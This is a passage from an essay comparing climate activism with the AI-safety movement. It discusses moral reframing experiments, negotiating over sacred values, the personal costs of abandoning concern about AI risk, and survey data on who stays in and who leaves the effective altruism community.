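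Climate activists agree with the IPCC about what is causing the warming and that it is dangerous, but some of their public claims go much further. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in 2019 that science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century, a projection that does not appear in the IPCC's assessments. The IPCC estimated that the world as a whole would need to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Extinction Rebellion called for net zero by 2025, though this was a demand rather than a factual claim, and activists can argue that rich countries should move first.

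Activists can be right about the central question and still exaggerate the scale of the danger. But one leader's claim doesn't show what ordinary members believe. Researchers could ask members how much warming and how many deaths they expect by 2100 under current policies, and compare the answers with the IPCC's ranges.

Some activists are scientists themselves. The psychologist Samuel Finnerty spent two years with Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, whose members used lab coats and peer-reviewed papers to give their protests legitimacy. They also had to manage the tension between activism and professional norms of neutrality. These scientists could correct exaggerations, but their authority could also make exaggerations more convincing.

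### Did disruption change public opinion?

Extinction Rebellion disrupted London for ten days in April 2019. Researchers who tracked British opinion through the protests concluded that the disruption probably raised concern about the environment without polarising people. In an accompanying experiment, news reports raised or lowered support for environmental activism depending on the outlet.

*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (DeWeerdt, 2025) describes later research with a similar result. Extreme protests can turn people against the groups that stage them, but may increase concern about climate change. If the same holds for AI, the hunger strikes could raise concern about AI even if most people disliked the strikers. But climate protesters were reminding the public of a danger scientists had been confirming for years. People who first hear about AI catastrophe from a hunger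 striker have less reason to take it seriously, so the effect may be smaller.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate scientists have published projections of warming since the 1970s, and most of the early ones were close to the warming that followed, after adjusting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such record. AI also has no equivalent of the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report comes closest, but it describes experts as divided over the most extreme risks.

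A scientific consensus makes exaggeration easier to detect. Anyone could compare Hallam's claim of six billion deaths with the IPCC's reports. There is no agreed estimate of AI risk, so nobody can make the same comparison when a campaigner says there is a 90% chance that everyone will die, or an optimist says there is none.

The climate movement's accuracy is also weak evidence that devoted people reason well, because activists could have adopted the correct view of warming by trusting scientists, much as most people do. AI safety campaigners and their critics have to judge for themselves or choose which experts to trust, so group loyalty has more room to influence their answer. The claim that climate change will destroy civilisation is a fairer comparison for AI catastrophe. Neither claim has a forecasting record, and climate activists are more likely to go beyond the evidence about the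 end of civilisation than about the causes of warming.

### People who joined both movements

Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in late 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry. Transformer reports that the group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Extinction Rebellion has demanded an assembly on climate. An assembly might reject a ban on AI, and any member of Pull the Plug who would accept that decision does not hold a ban sacred. Lurken described the catastrophic scenarios as "less likely but very serious" and said that campaigners need not choose between them and the harms AI is already causing.

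Guido Reichstadter also campaigned on climate before AI. He told Morgan that he first worried about very powerful AI in college, and that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the danger seem concrete. If he remembers correctly, he did not take up AI simply because he wanted a new cause. But he did bring his method, civil resistance, from his earlier campaigns. During his abortion-rights protest in 2022 he said that "civil resistance works", and Stop AI makes the same argument from history on its website.

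Finnerty (2024), in *Scientists as Activists*, found that people with a broader sense of self and of who deserves their moral concern were more likely to be environmental activists. This outlook might lead one person to take up several causes, but two well-known activists are too few to show this.

The movements also overlap because AI uses electricity and water. Marchers at Pull the Plug and PauseAI's London protest in early 2026 often mentioned data centres. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march. Some marchers were probably there to protect the climate from AI, so the size of the crowd is weak evidence of how many feared human extinction.

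## Does arguing in the other side's moral terms work?

The marchers in London had different moral reasons for wanting AI to slow down. Some wanted to protect the climate, others their jobs or human survival. A campaigner could try to win over outsiders through what psychologists call moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's. If it works, people could change their position on AI without giving up anything they hold sacred.

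### Same-sex marriage as patriotism

In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) review a decade of research on the technique, much of it their own. They rely on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity). In surveys, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on the other three.

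In four of their experiments, participants read a short article and then rated a policy on a five-point scale. The table shows how much more support the policy had, within the intended audience, among readers of the reframed article than among readers of the comparison article.

| Policy and sample | Comparison article | Reframed article | Audience | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act (258 people) | Health cover is a basic right | Uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives | 0.38 |
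| High military spending (306) | The military unites the country and keeps it strong | The military helps poor people overcome inequality | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage (261) | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 |
| English as the official language (278) | The history of ties | Immigrants would face less discrimination | Liberals | 0.42 |

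In the marriage experiment, a third group read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the patriotic article supported same-sex marriage more than those who read about skiing (by 0.52 points), while the usual argument about equality made no difference. The appeal to loyalty therefore raised support, and the gap between the two arguments was not just a backlash against the usual one.

But the samples leaned left, and the researchers estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant. In the health-care experiment, that person scored about 4.7 on a scale where 4 meant moderate and 7 very conservative. The result is therefore weak evidence about firm conservatives, and even weaker evidence about people with a sacred commitment. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so the experiments don't show whether the effect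 lasts, although in another team's research, appeals to conservative values increased recycling among conservatives for 14 weeks.

### Why speakers rarely do it

Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered a chance of a $50 bonus for persuasive arguments. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives stress, while 74% appealed to liberal values. About a third contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Of 84 conservatives who argued for English as the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

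Willer told Stanford News (2015) that moral reframing "is not intuitive to people". But when the researchers showed people a usual argument and a reframed one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side. Of those who picked it, 20% of liberals and 6% of conservatives still would not have sent it.

Feinberg and Willer suggest that some people refuse on principle to argue in the other side's moral terms, because arguing from a value they reject feels like a taboo trade-off or might strengthen that value. Devoted campaigners could be more reluctant than most. Someone who thinks rivalry between nations is driving a reckless race to build AI may be unwilling to argue that a pause would help her country stay ahead, even if she expects the argument to work.

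### Later tests

Stricter tests, mostly on environmental issues, have been less favourable. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, had found that conservatives responded to environmental appeals based on patriotism and similar values, partly because they took the author for a fellow conservative. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated that research in two preregistered studies, and the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Kim, Hammond and Milfont, in *Do environmental messages emphasising binding morals promote conservatives’ pro-environmentalism?*, also found no evidence that messages about loyalty, authority or purity won conservatives over.

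A larger comparison, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points and worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans. None increased donations to environmental causes. Voelkel had earlier published favourable results on reframing with Feinberg and with Willer, so he had no obvious reason to want reframing to fail.

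Reframing has done better in election experiments. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports two experiments, with 4,138 people in total, in which an imaginary presidential candidate gained support when he presented left-wing economic policies in terms of values with wider appeal. Participants may have learned something about the candidate from his values, whereas readers of a message about climate change learn little about its author.

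Speakers may also guess the audience's values wrongly. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern and support for policies, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner who talks to every conservative about purity will therefore often be wrong. Asking first is safer. In an abortion-rights experiment that Feinberg and Willer describe, door-to-door canvassers asked residents about their values early in the conversation, and an appeal to one of those values was persuasive.

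### Persuaded, but harder to bargain with

Moral arguments can also lead people to see their opinion as a moral matter. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, gave Americans messages against two technologies, one for crime surveillance and one that helps companies decide whom to hire. The moral messages described harm, discrimination or lost liberty, while the nonmoral ones described high costs and inefficiency. A control group read a neutral description. The table shows how much each message changed people's responses relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

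| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost | −0.43 | −0.10 (p = .08) |
| Hiring algorithms (1,590) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithms (1,015) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

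Moral and nonmoral messages reduced support by similar amounts, but the moral ones made people more likely to connect their opinion with right and wrong, while the nonmoral ones made them less likely to.

The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants considered two politicians who shared their opinion, one of whom would never make concessions. Those who had read the moral message supported the uncompromising politician more than the control group did, by 0.22 standard deviations. Participants then played a game for real money, choosing one of six policies that ranged from full use of the algorithm to none. They expected a partner with the opposite opinion, and a deal required both to choose the same policy. People who had read the moral message made smaller concessions than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This effect is small. If we drew one person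 at random from each group, the one who had read the moral message would make the smaller concession about 55% of the time. The message about costs weakened people's moral conviction but did not make them more willing to compromise than the control group.

These experiments are better evidence about moral language than about reframing. Kodapanakkal and colleagues predicted that people whose opinions rested on concerns about harm or liberty would respond most to a message that appealed to the same concern, but they found no such effect. Every message opposed a technology, so the experiments did not test whether Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is murder hardens his readers' views in the same way.

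Moral language may help a campaign that needs marchers, since other research links moral conviction with collective action, but it may also make compromise harder. Most campaigns must eventually decide whether to accept less than they asked for. Suppose a group recruits supporters by telling them that superintelligence is an unforgivable gamble with their children's lives, and a legislature then offers only a two-year ban on recursive self-improvement. The group's leaders may think the bill is worth having, while their supporters see it as a betrayal. If the group had argued instead that companies can't control their products and that the public will bear the consequences of accidents, its supporters might accept the bill, but fewer of them might have been willing to march.

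### Recognition before bargaining

In a negotiation, neither side needs to convert the other. In the settler and refugee experiments, a symbolic concession softened opposition among people whom an offer of money had angered. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod put similar questions to leaders in 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused to give up the right of return for any amount of aid, but called an apology important "as a beginning". Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he would seriously consider a two-state solution if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He also made demands about textbooks and the border. Both men treated recognition as a first step towards talks on material issues.

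Atran and Axelrod give the example of Israel, which was desperately short of money after 1948 but would not discuss reparations until West Germany had publicly acknowledged the murder and suffering of the Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in parliament in 1951. Atran and Axelrod call his statement half-hearted, because he claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough to start the process.

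Negotiators can also reinterpret a value without asking anyone to give it up. In the Second World War the United States had promised to accept only Japan's unconditional surrender, and Japan insisted on keeping its emperor. The Americans made clear that he could keep his title, and still called the surrender unconditional. Leaders can also postpone a value. Lincoln, for example, was willing to delay emancipation to save the Union. A campaigner who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence could accept a temporary one first, without conceding that it should ever end.

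The examples are persuasive illustrations, but Atran and Axelrod chose them knowing how they had turned out, and leaders aren't bound by what they say in interviews. Atran and Axelrod also describe failures, such as the American apology for abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, which many people in the Arab and Muslim world dismissed as insincere because it blamed a few soldiers. Leaders can also lose support at home by making such gestures. Atran and Axelrod wonder whether this happened to Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, when he prepared to express regret to Palestinian refugees. In *Making Sense of the Sacred*, the philosopher Kevin Gibson (2011) also recommends giving considerable weight to ritual and symbolic gestures.

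### Who is in the coalition against superintelligence?

Published experiments that test moral reframing on AI catastrophe are hard to find. Kodapanakkal's research on hiring algorithms comes closest. Social Change Lab research, cited in Transformer, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That would help a campaigner choose a subject, but someone who fears armed drones may see no reason to stop a chatbot company from training a larger model.

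Campaigners have still tried to reach religious and conservative audiences. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump as people of faith. They supported AI tools that cure diseases, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. The Vatican had warned in a January 2025 document that putting a human invention in God's place is idolatry.

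The broadest coalition formed around the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published in October 2025. Signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The list shows that people with very different values can support the same demand, but it is not evidence that reframing persuaded any of them. They may have agreed already, and signing required little of them.

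Such a coalition may split once it starts to succeed. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, signatories who feared only an accident should drop their opposition, but those who thought it usurped God's place would not. The London marchers might split sooner. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, told them that "we do not agree on everything" but that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. A law that paid illustrators for the use of their work might satisfy the picture-book authors at the march without reducing the risk of extinction.

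### An exchange between safety and open source

Suppose that Leila, a safety campaigner, wants a rule against releasing the most capable open-weight models, and Marcus, who maintains one, wants to prevent any such rule. She usually talks about catastrophe and he usually talks about freedom.

Leila could argue in Marcus's terms by saying that a few companies are secretly building systems that might let them control everyone else. She could propose strict limits and outside inspection for those companies, and a legal guarantee that people may build and share anything below a stated level of capability. Marcus could argue in Leila's terms by saying that safety researchers shouldn't have to trust a company's account of its own model. He could add that if anyone can download a model, anyone can look for dangerous behaviour in it, and no single executive can hide the findings.

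They might discover that both distrust concentrated power and want independent testing. Each could also make a concession of the kind Atran and Axelrod recommend. Leila could acknowledge that licensing would give large companies real power over small developers, and Marcus could acknowledge that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Sincerity would matter, because if Leila opposed limits on a closed company she admired, Marcus would have good reason to think her talk of freedom was a tactic.

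The exchange could also expose a factual disagreement. Marcus may think that releasing a certain kind of model would prevent ten serious cyberattacks by helping defenders find flaws, and would cause four. Leila may think that it would prevent four and cause ten. Records from earlier releases could bring their estimates closer together. They would help much less in estimating the chance that a release ends in an irreversible catastrophe, which Leila puts at one in 10,000.

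Even if Marcus and Leila agreed on every number, Marcus could believe that people have a right to run whatever software they like, while Leila believed that nobody has a right to impose a risk of death on everyone else. Each can describe their own position in the other's terms, but they would still have to decide which claim takes priority when the two conflict. If Marcus holds openness sacred, he may reject the capability limit that made the compromise possible, because any limit would trade away some openness. He might accept it more readily if it were presented as a tragic choice between freedom and lives than as a favour to large companies.

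## What does it cost a member to abandon concern about AI risk?

Suppose Marcus persuaded Leila, a safety campaigner, that AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. She would have no reason to continue her work, and she might also lose a grant, some friends and the reputation she had built by warning people. These are exit costs, meaning the work, money, friends and sense of self that a member loses by leaving a movement. They could lead Leila to avoid the evidence that would change her mind, or to change her mind and tell nobody, even though they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

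### What there is to lose

Nobody appears to have measured these costs among people who work on AI safety, so the table shows how each one might plausibly operate.

| What a member could lose | Why they might be slow to change their mind | Why they might be slow to say so |
|---|---|---|
| Job | They spend the working day among arguments for concern | They need another job first |
| Grants | Each application requires them to restate the case for concern | They wait until the money runs out |
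| Housing | Housemates who share the concern answer each doubt as it comes up | A row could mean moving out |
| Friends | The people they trust most all agree | They fear hurting or losing those people |
| Reputation | They have published a high estimate and want it to be right | Opponents will quote the retraction |
| Self-image | If they were wrong, years of sacrifice look wasted | They don't yet know how to describe themselves |

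Members differ greatly in how much they lose by abandoning the concern. A researcher who can train large models may earn more after leaving, because AI companies want the same skills. A campaigner whose contacts and experience all lie within the movement has much more to lose, and a student volunteer may have almost nothing to lose.

The sociologist Helen Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left important roles, including nuns, doctors and spouses. In *Becoming an Ex* (1988) she described a sequence of first doubts, a search for alternatives, a turning point, and building an identity as a former member. If members of the AI safety movement go through similar stages, a public announcement would come long after the first doubts, and using it to date a change of mind would give too late a date. But Ebaugh interviewed people who had left, so we can learn little from her account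 about those who doubted and stayed.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members can either leave or complain, and that loyalty makes them slower to leave. This can help an organisation because loyal members stay and argue, but leaders have less reason to listen to critics who would lose too much by leaving. A movement could therefore lose its internal critics either because leaving is easy and they go before persuading anyone, or because leaving is hard and they stay but keep quiet.

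### Reduction, removal and replacement

A better salary elsewhere may not make up for leaving if a member is fused with the cause. *Identity Fusion, Extreme Pro-Group Behavior, and the Path to Defusion* (Fredman, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2015) describes membership as an all-absorbing goal in itself for fused people. The 2024 revision of fusion theory by Swann and colleagues proposes three routes to defusion, the weakening or loss of fusion.

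Reduction weakens a person's ties to the group. Mosab Hassan Yousef, a member of Hamas, became disillusioned when he saw its leaders harming their own side, and eventually left. Removal separates the person from the group, as prison does. After the Sri Lankan government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, former fighters who stayed in touch with one another held more extreme views than those who didn't, although the most extreme may have been more eager to stay in touch. Replacement gives the person something else to fuse with. Yousef joined a Christian Bible group, and a British project encouraged prisoners to bond with a local football club instead of a gang.

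Swann and colleagues think replacement is the most attractive route because people keep a source of support while they change. They call their proposals speculation, and the studies behind them are small and mostly concern terrorists and gang members. Prison, for example, seemed to reduce fusion in a sample of jihadist women but not in a sample of jihadist men. But peaceful movements have equivalent routes. A member of the AI safety movement might lose faith after a leader's misconduct, drift away after moving to another city, or join a company whose staff think differently.

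Criticism from outsiders is a risky way to weaken fusion. Swann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bélanger and co-authors, in which messages attacking an extremist group's legitimacy increased support for it among the people most at risk of radicalisation. Recalling their own doubts can temporarily lower people's fusion. In other experiments, ostracism made strongly fused people more determined to stay in their group and more willing to donate to it. Opponents who mock people for fearing AI may therefore strengthen the commitment of the most devoted. But most people do not react to corrections in this way, and Bélanger's result concerned an unusual minority.

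It may also be harder to leave an idea than a group, because people cannot be locked away from an idea or mistreated by it in the way Hamas's leaders mistreated their followers. The imprisoned jihadists who felt closer to Islam than to other Muslims fit this pattern, though the samples were again small. Swann and colleagues accept that an idea can disappoint people by failing in practice, as they say communism did. A member of the AI safety movement disgusted by a scandal might leave all its organisations and remain just as afraid of AI. However, this fear includes a prediction, so many uneventful years with very capable systems would give the member a reason to abandon it, and believers in God or liberty never get a reason of that kind.

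### The founders of Mechanize

The best-documented departure took place in April 2025, when Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced a start-up called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces and training data to help AI developers automate all work in the economy. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Besiroglu was one of Epoch's seven founders. When Epoch announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, it presented its research as support for AI strategy.

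Fortune reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied to Besiroglu's announcement, "You are a traitor". Barnett complained that she had also called him a "sellout and traitor". He said he still considered himself an effective altruist because he believed in using evidence to improve the world and in prioritizing problems by their scale. He thought slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other values did.

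Barnett's history complicates that charge, because he had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years before the launch. Others who knew the founders' views said all three had long doubted the standard arguments for catastrophe. The movement tolerated his opinions during that time, and the outrage came when he acted on them. One critic told him that founding a company meant this was no longer merely an academic disagreement.

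Some of the anger was about trust rather than doctrine. Critics said the founders had built their skills and reputations with money from people who wanted to make AI safer, and were now using those skills and reputations to speed up AI development. Barnett replied that no funder had given him money earmarked for slowing AI, and that the company would make no substantial use of tools from his earlier jobs. A person can object to such a career move without holding anything sacred, just as environmentalists would resent a lawyer who trained with them and then joined a logging company.

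The insult to Barnett may matter less than its effect on the next person who has doubts. During the dispute, one person asked whether an organisation whose views had changed might owe unspent money back to its donors. Others wanted organisations to screen recruits more carefully for shared values. Either practice would give staff a reason to hide their doubts. An Epoch employee warned that such attitudes would create an intellectual bubble, and another participant asked how an organisation could forecast AI well if it hired only people committed to one forecast.

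Many responses were milder than Elmore's. One commenter told Barnett that he judged Elmore, not Barnett, for her remark. Another critic had accused Barnett of betraying funders who wanted to slow AI down, but corrected that description after a fellow critic pointed out that the funders had aimed to understand AI trends. Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, and Besiroglu and Erdil expected to stay at Epoch for about another month. An annual round-up of the forum has named Barnett among its posters of the year.

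The founders also had a financial reason to leave. A comment in the forum thread *casebash's shortform* suggested that they chose not to wait because they wanted to "cash in on the current AI boom". A reply called this a caricature but agreed that the company was probably not the most altruistic option, even on the founders' own views. Barnett's opinions had not changed when the company was launched, which counts against the idea that he adopted them for the money. Even so, a person gives up less by moving towards a profitable opinion than by moving away from one.

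### Dissenters who stayed, and others who paid

Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch with Besiroglu and leads it, did not join Mechanize. During the dispute he said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. He supported faster development on balance and was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, though he worried about concentrated power. He kept his job. He said he had tried to be open about his changing views, but he changed his mind often and explaining every change took time. People probably often stay silent about such changes for this reason, without fearing punishment.

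Others have questioned the case for expecting catastrophe without losing their place in the movement. Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments in a 2018 talk and a long 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, and later became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded one of its top $50,000 prizes to Quintin Pope for an essay arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that AI systems will suddenly escape their creators' control. The award suggests that Open Philanthropy did not treat the danger as beyond question.

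But some critics describe heavy losses. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, published a critique of the field's ethics and methods. They wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it, partly because colleagues disagreed about whether the paper would put off funders. The philosopher Émile Torres wrote about existential risk for years as a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the far future), then became one of longtermism's fiercest critics. Torres objects mainly to its ethics, not to the claim that AI is dangerous. Torres has also found a new readership as a critic, which is an example of replacement.

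People who become more alarmed about AI can also lose influence. Members of the movement say that Elmore deliberately gave up much of her influence in effective altruism because she found it too cautious about AI. So what a person loses may depend partly on how far and how vocally they depart from the group's usual position, in either direction.

All these people spoke in public, so they are a poor guide to what most doubters expect. Someone who watched the Mechanize dispute and decided to say nothing would not appear in the record of it.

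### How many people leave

Most figures on departures describe effective altruism as a whole. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Todd (2020) reviewed six data sets and estimated how many people would become less involved over five years. He counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped engaging with the community and stopped working on anything it considered high-impact.

| Group | Estimated share who reduce their involvement over five years |
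|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with many friends or colleagues in the movement | 10% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged members | 20% |
| Enthusiasts without strong social ties to the movement | 30% |
| People who have pledged to donate but are otherwise little involved | 40% |

These estimates rest partly on small samples and personal judgement. Among 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014, Todd and his colleagues counted about ten who had dropped out six years later. None of the 14 staff and only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out. Todd suspects that social integration matters most, as one would expect if friends are a large part of what people lose by leaving. But people who are more convinced also tend to make more friends in a movement, so the pattern does not show that friendships keep doubters from leaving. Todd also warned that a scandal could increase departures, writing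 before the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor.

Later data are roughly consistent with this. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021) found that 95.3% of the people at one of its events who worked for effective altruist organisations were still involved about a year later. At that rate, about 21% would leave over five years. *Retention in EA*, a comparison with other movements, guesses that effective altruism keeps its members better than Southern Baptist megachurches or Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, but no better than vegetarianism. One would expect higher retention if members lost an unusual amount by leaving.

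Many people leave without saying so. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% stopped answering its messages, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. Some of those who stopped answering had probably changed their minds, but others may just have had a new email address.

Dissatisfaction with the focus on AI accounts for some of the drift away from effective altruism. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024, *Updates on community health survey results*) surveyed 398 effective altruists around the end of 2023 and found that 39% had become less engaged over the past year, while 29% had become more engaged. Of those who explained any dissatisfaction, 16% said too much focus on AI, extinction risks or the far future was a very important reason. But 31% of the whole sample had stopped using the name "EA"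 while still promoting its ideas, so the number of people who stop calling themselves effective altruists can exceed the number who have changed their beliefs.

The closest figures for AI safety itself come from MATS, a programme that trains researchers in the field. Of the 72 former participants who answered its 2024 survey, 78% were still working on AI alignment or control, and one was working on making AI more capable. The respondents made up 46% of the people MATS had trained in its first four rounds. If none of the others still worked on safety, the share for everyone trained in those rounds would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. MATS later heard from two more alumni who worked on AI capabilities.

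### The doubters a survey misses

Suppose a movement has 100 members, all convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. Over five years 30 come to doubt it, and 20 of those leave. Researchers who then surveyed the 80 remaining members would find ten doubters and conclude that 12.5% of members had changed their minds, when 30% had. If half of the remaining doubters hid their opinion, the survey would find only five, or about 6%.

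AI risk may have become a higher priority in effective altruism partly because people who cared less about it left. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose priority has risen steadily since the surveys first included them. *EA Survey 2022* found that people who gave more priority to causes concerned with the far future, including AI safety, were more likely to expect to stay (a correlation of .29). But the rise could equally reflect members responding to rapid progress in AI, and surveys of whoever is present each year cannot separate the two explanations.

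To correct for this, researchers would have to list the members at the start and question the same people later, including those who had left. Todd describes a similar ideal study, with detailed information collected at the start and persistent follow-up after five years so that nobody goes missing. Researchers could still make an estimate without reaching everyone. If they found ten of the 20 leavers and all ten had come to doubt, they could count each one twice, giving 20 doubters among the leavers and 30 in total. If only five of the ten doubted, because the others had left to raise children or had burned out, the estimate would be 20 in total. This works only if the leavers they reach are typical of the rest, and people who left in anger may be the least willing to answer a survey from their old movement. An independent researcher would probably get more replies.

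Even if the researchers reached none of the members who left, they could report a range. Ten of the original 100 members are known to doubt and 20 are missing, so the true share of doubters is between 10% and 30%. Reporting 12.5% would be misleading because it leaves out the 20 missing members.

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that lose their worried staff. If 30 of a company's 100 employees fear a catastrophe and 20 of them resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, a survey of the remaining 80 will find that 12.5% are worried, although nobody has become less worried. Leaving can also be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such agreements.

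If the people who leave each side join the other, the two sides also move further apart, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of the movement's 100 members and 30 of the company's 100 employees are worried, a gap of 40 percentage points. If 20 doubters leave the movement for the company and 20 worried employees go the other way, 90% of the movement and 10% of the company are then worried, a gap of 80 points.
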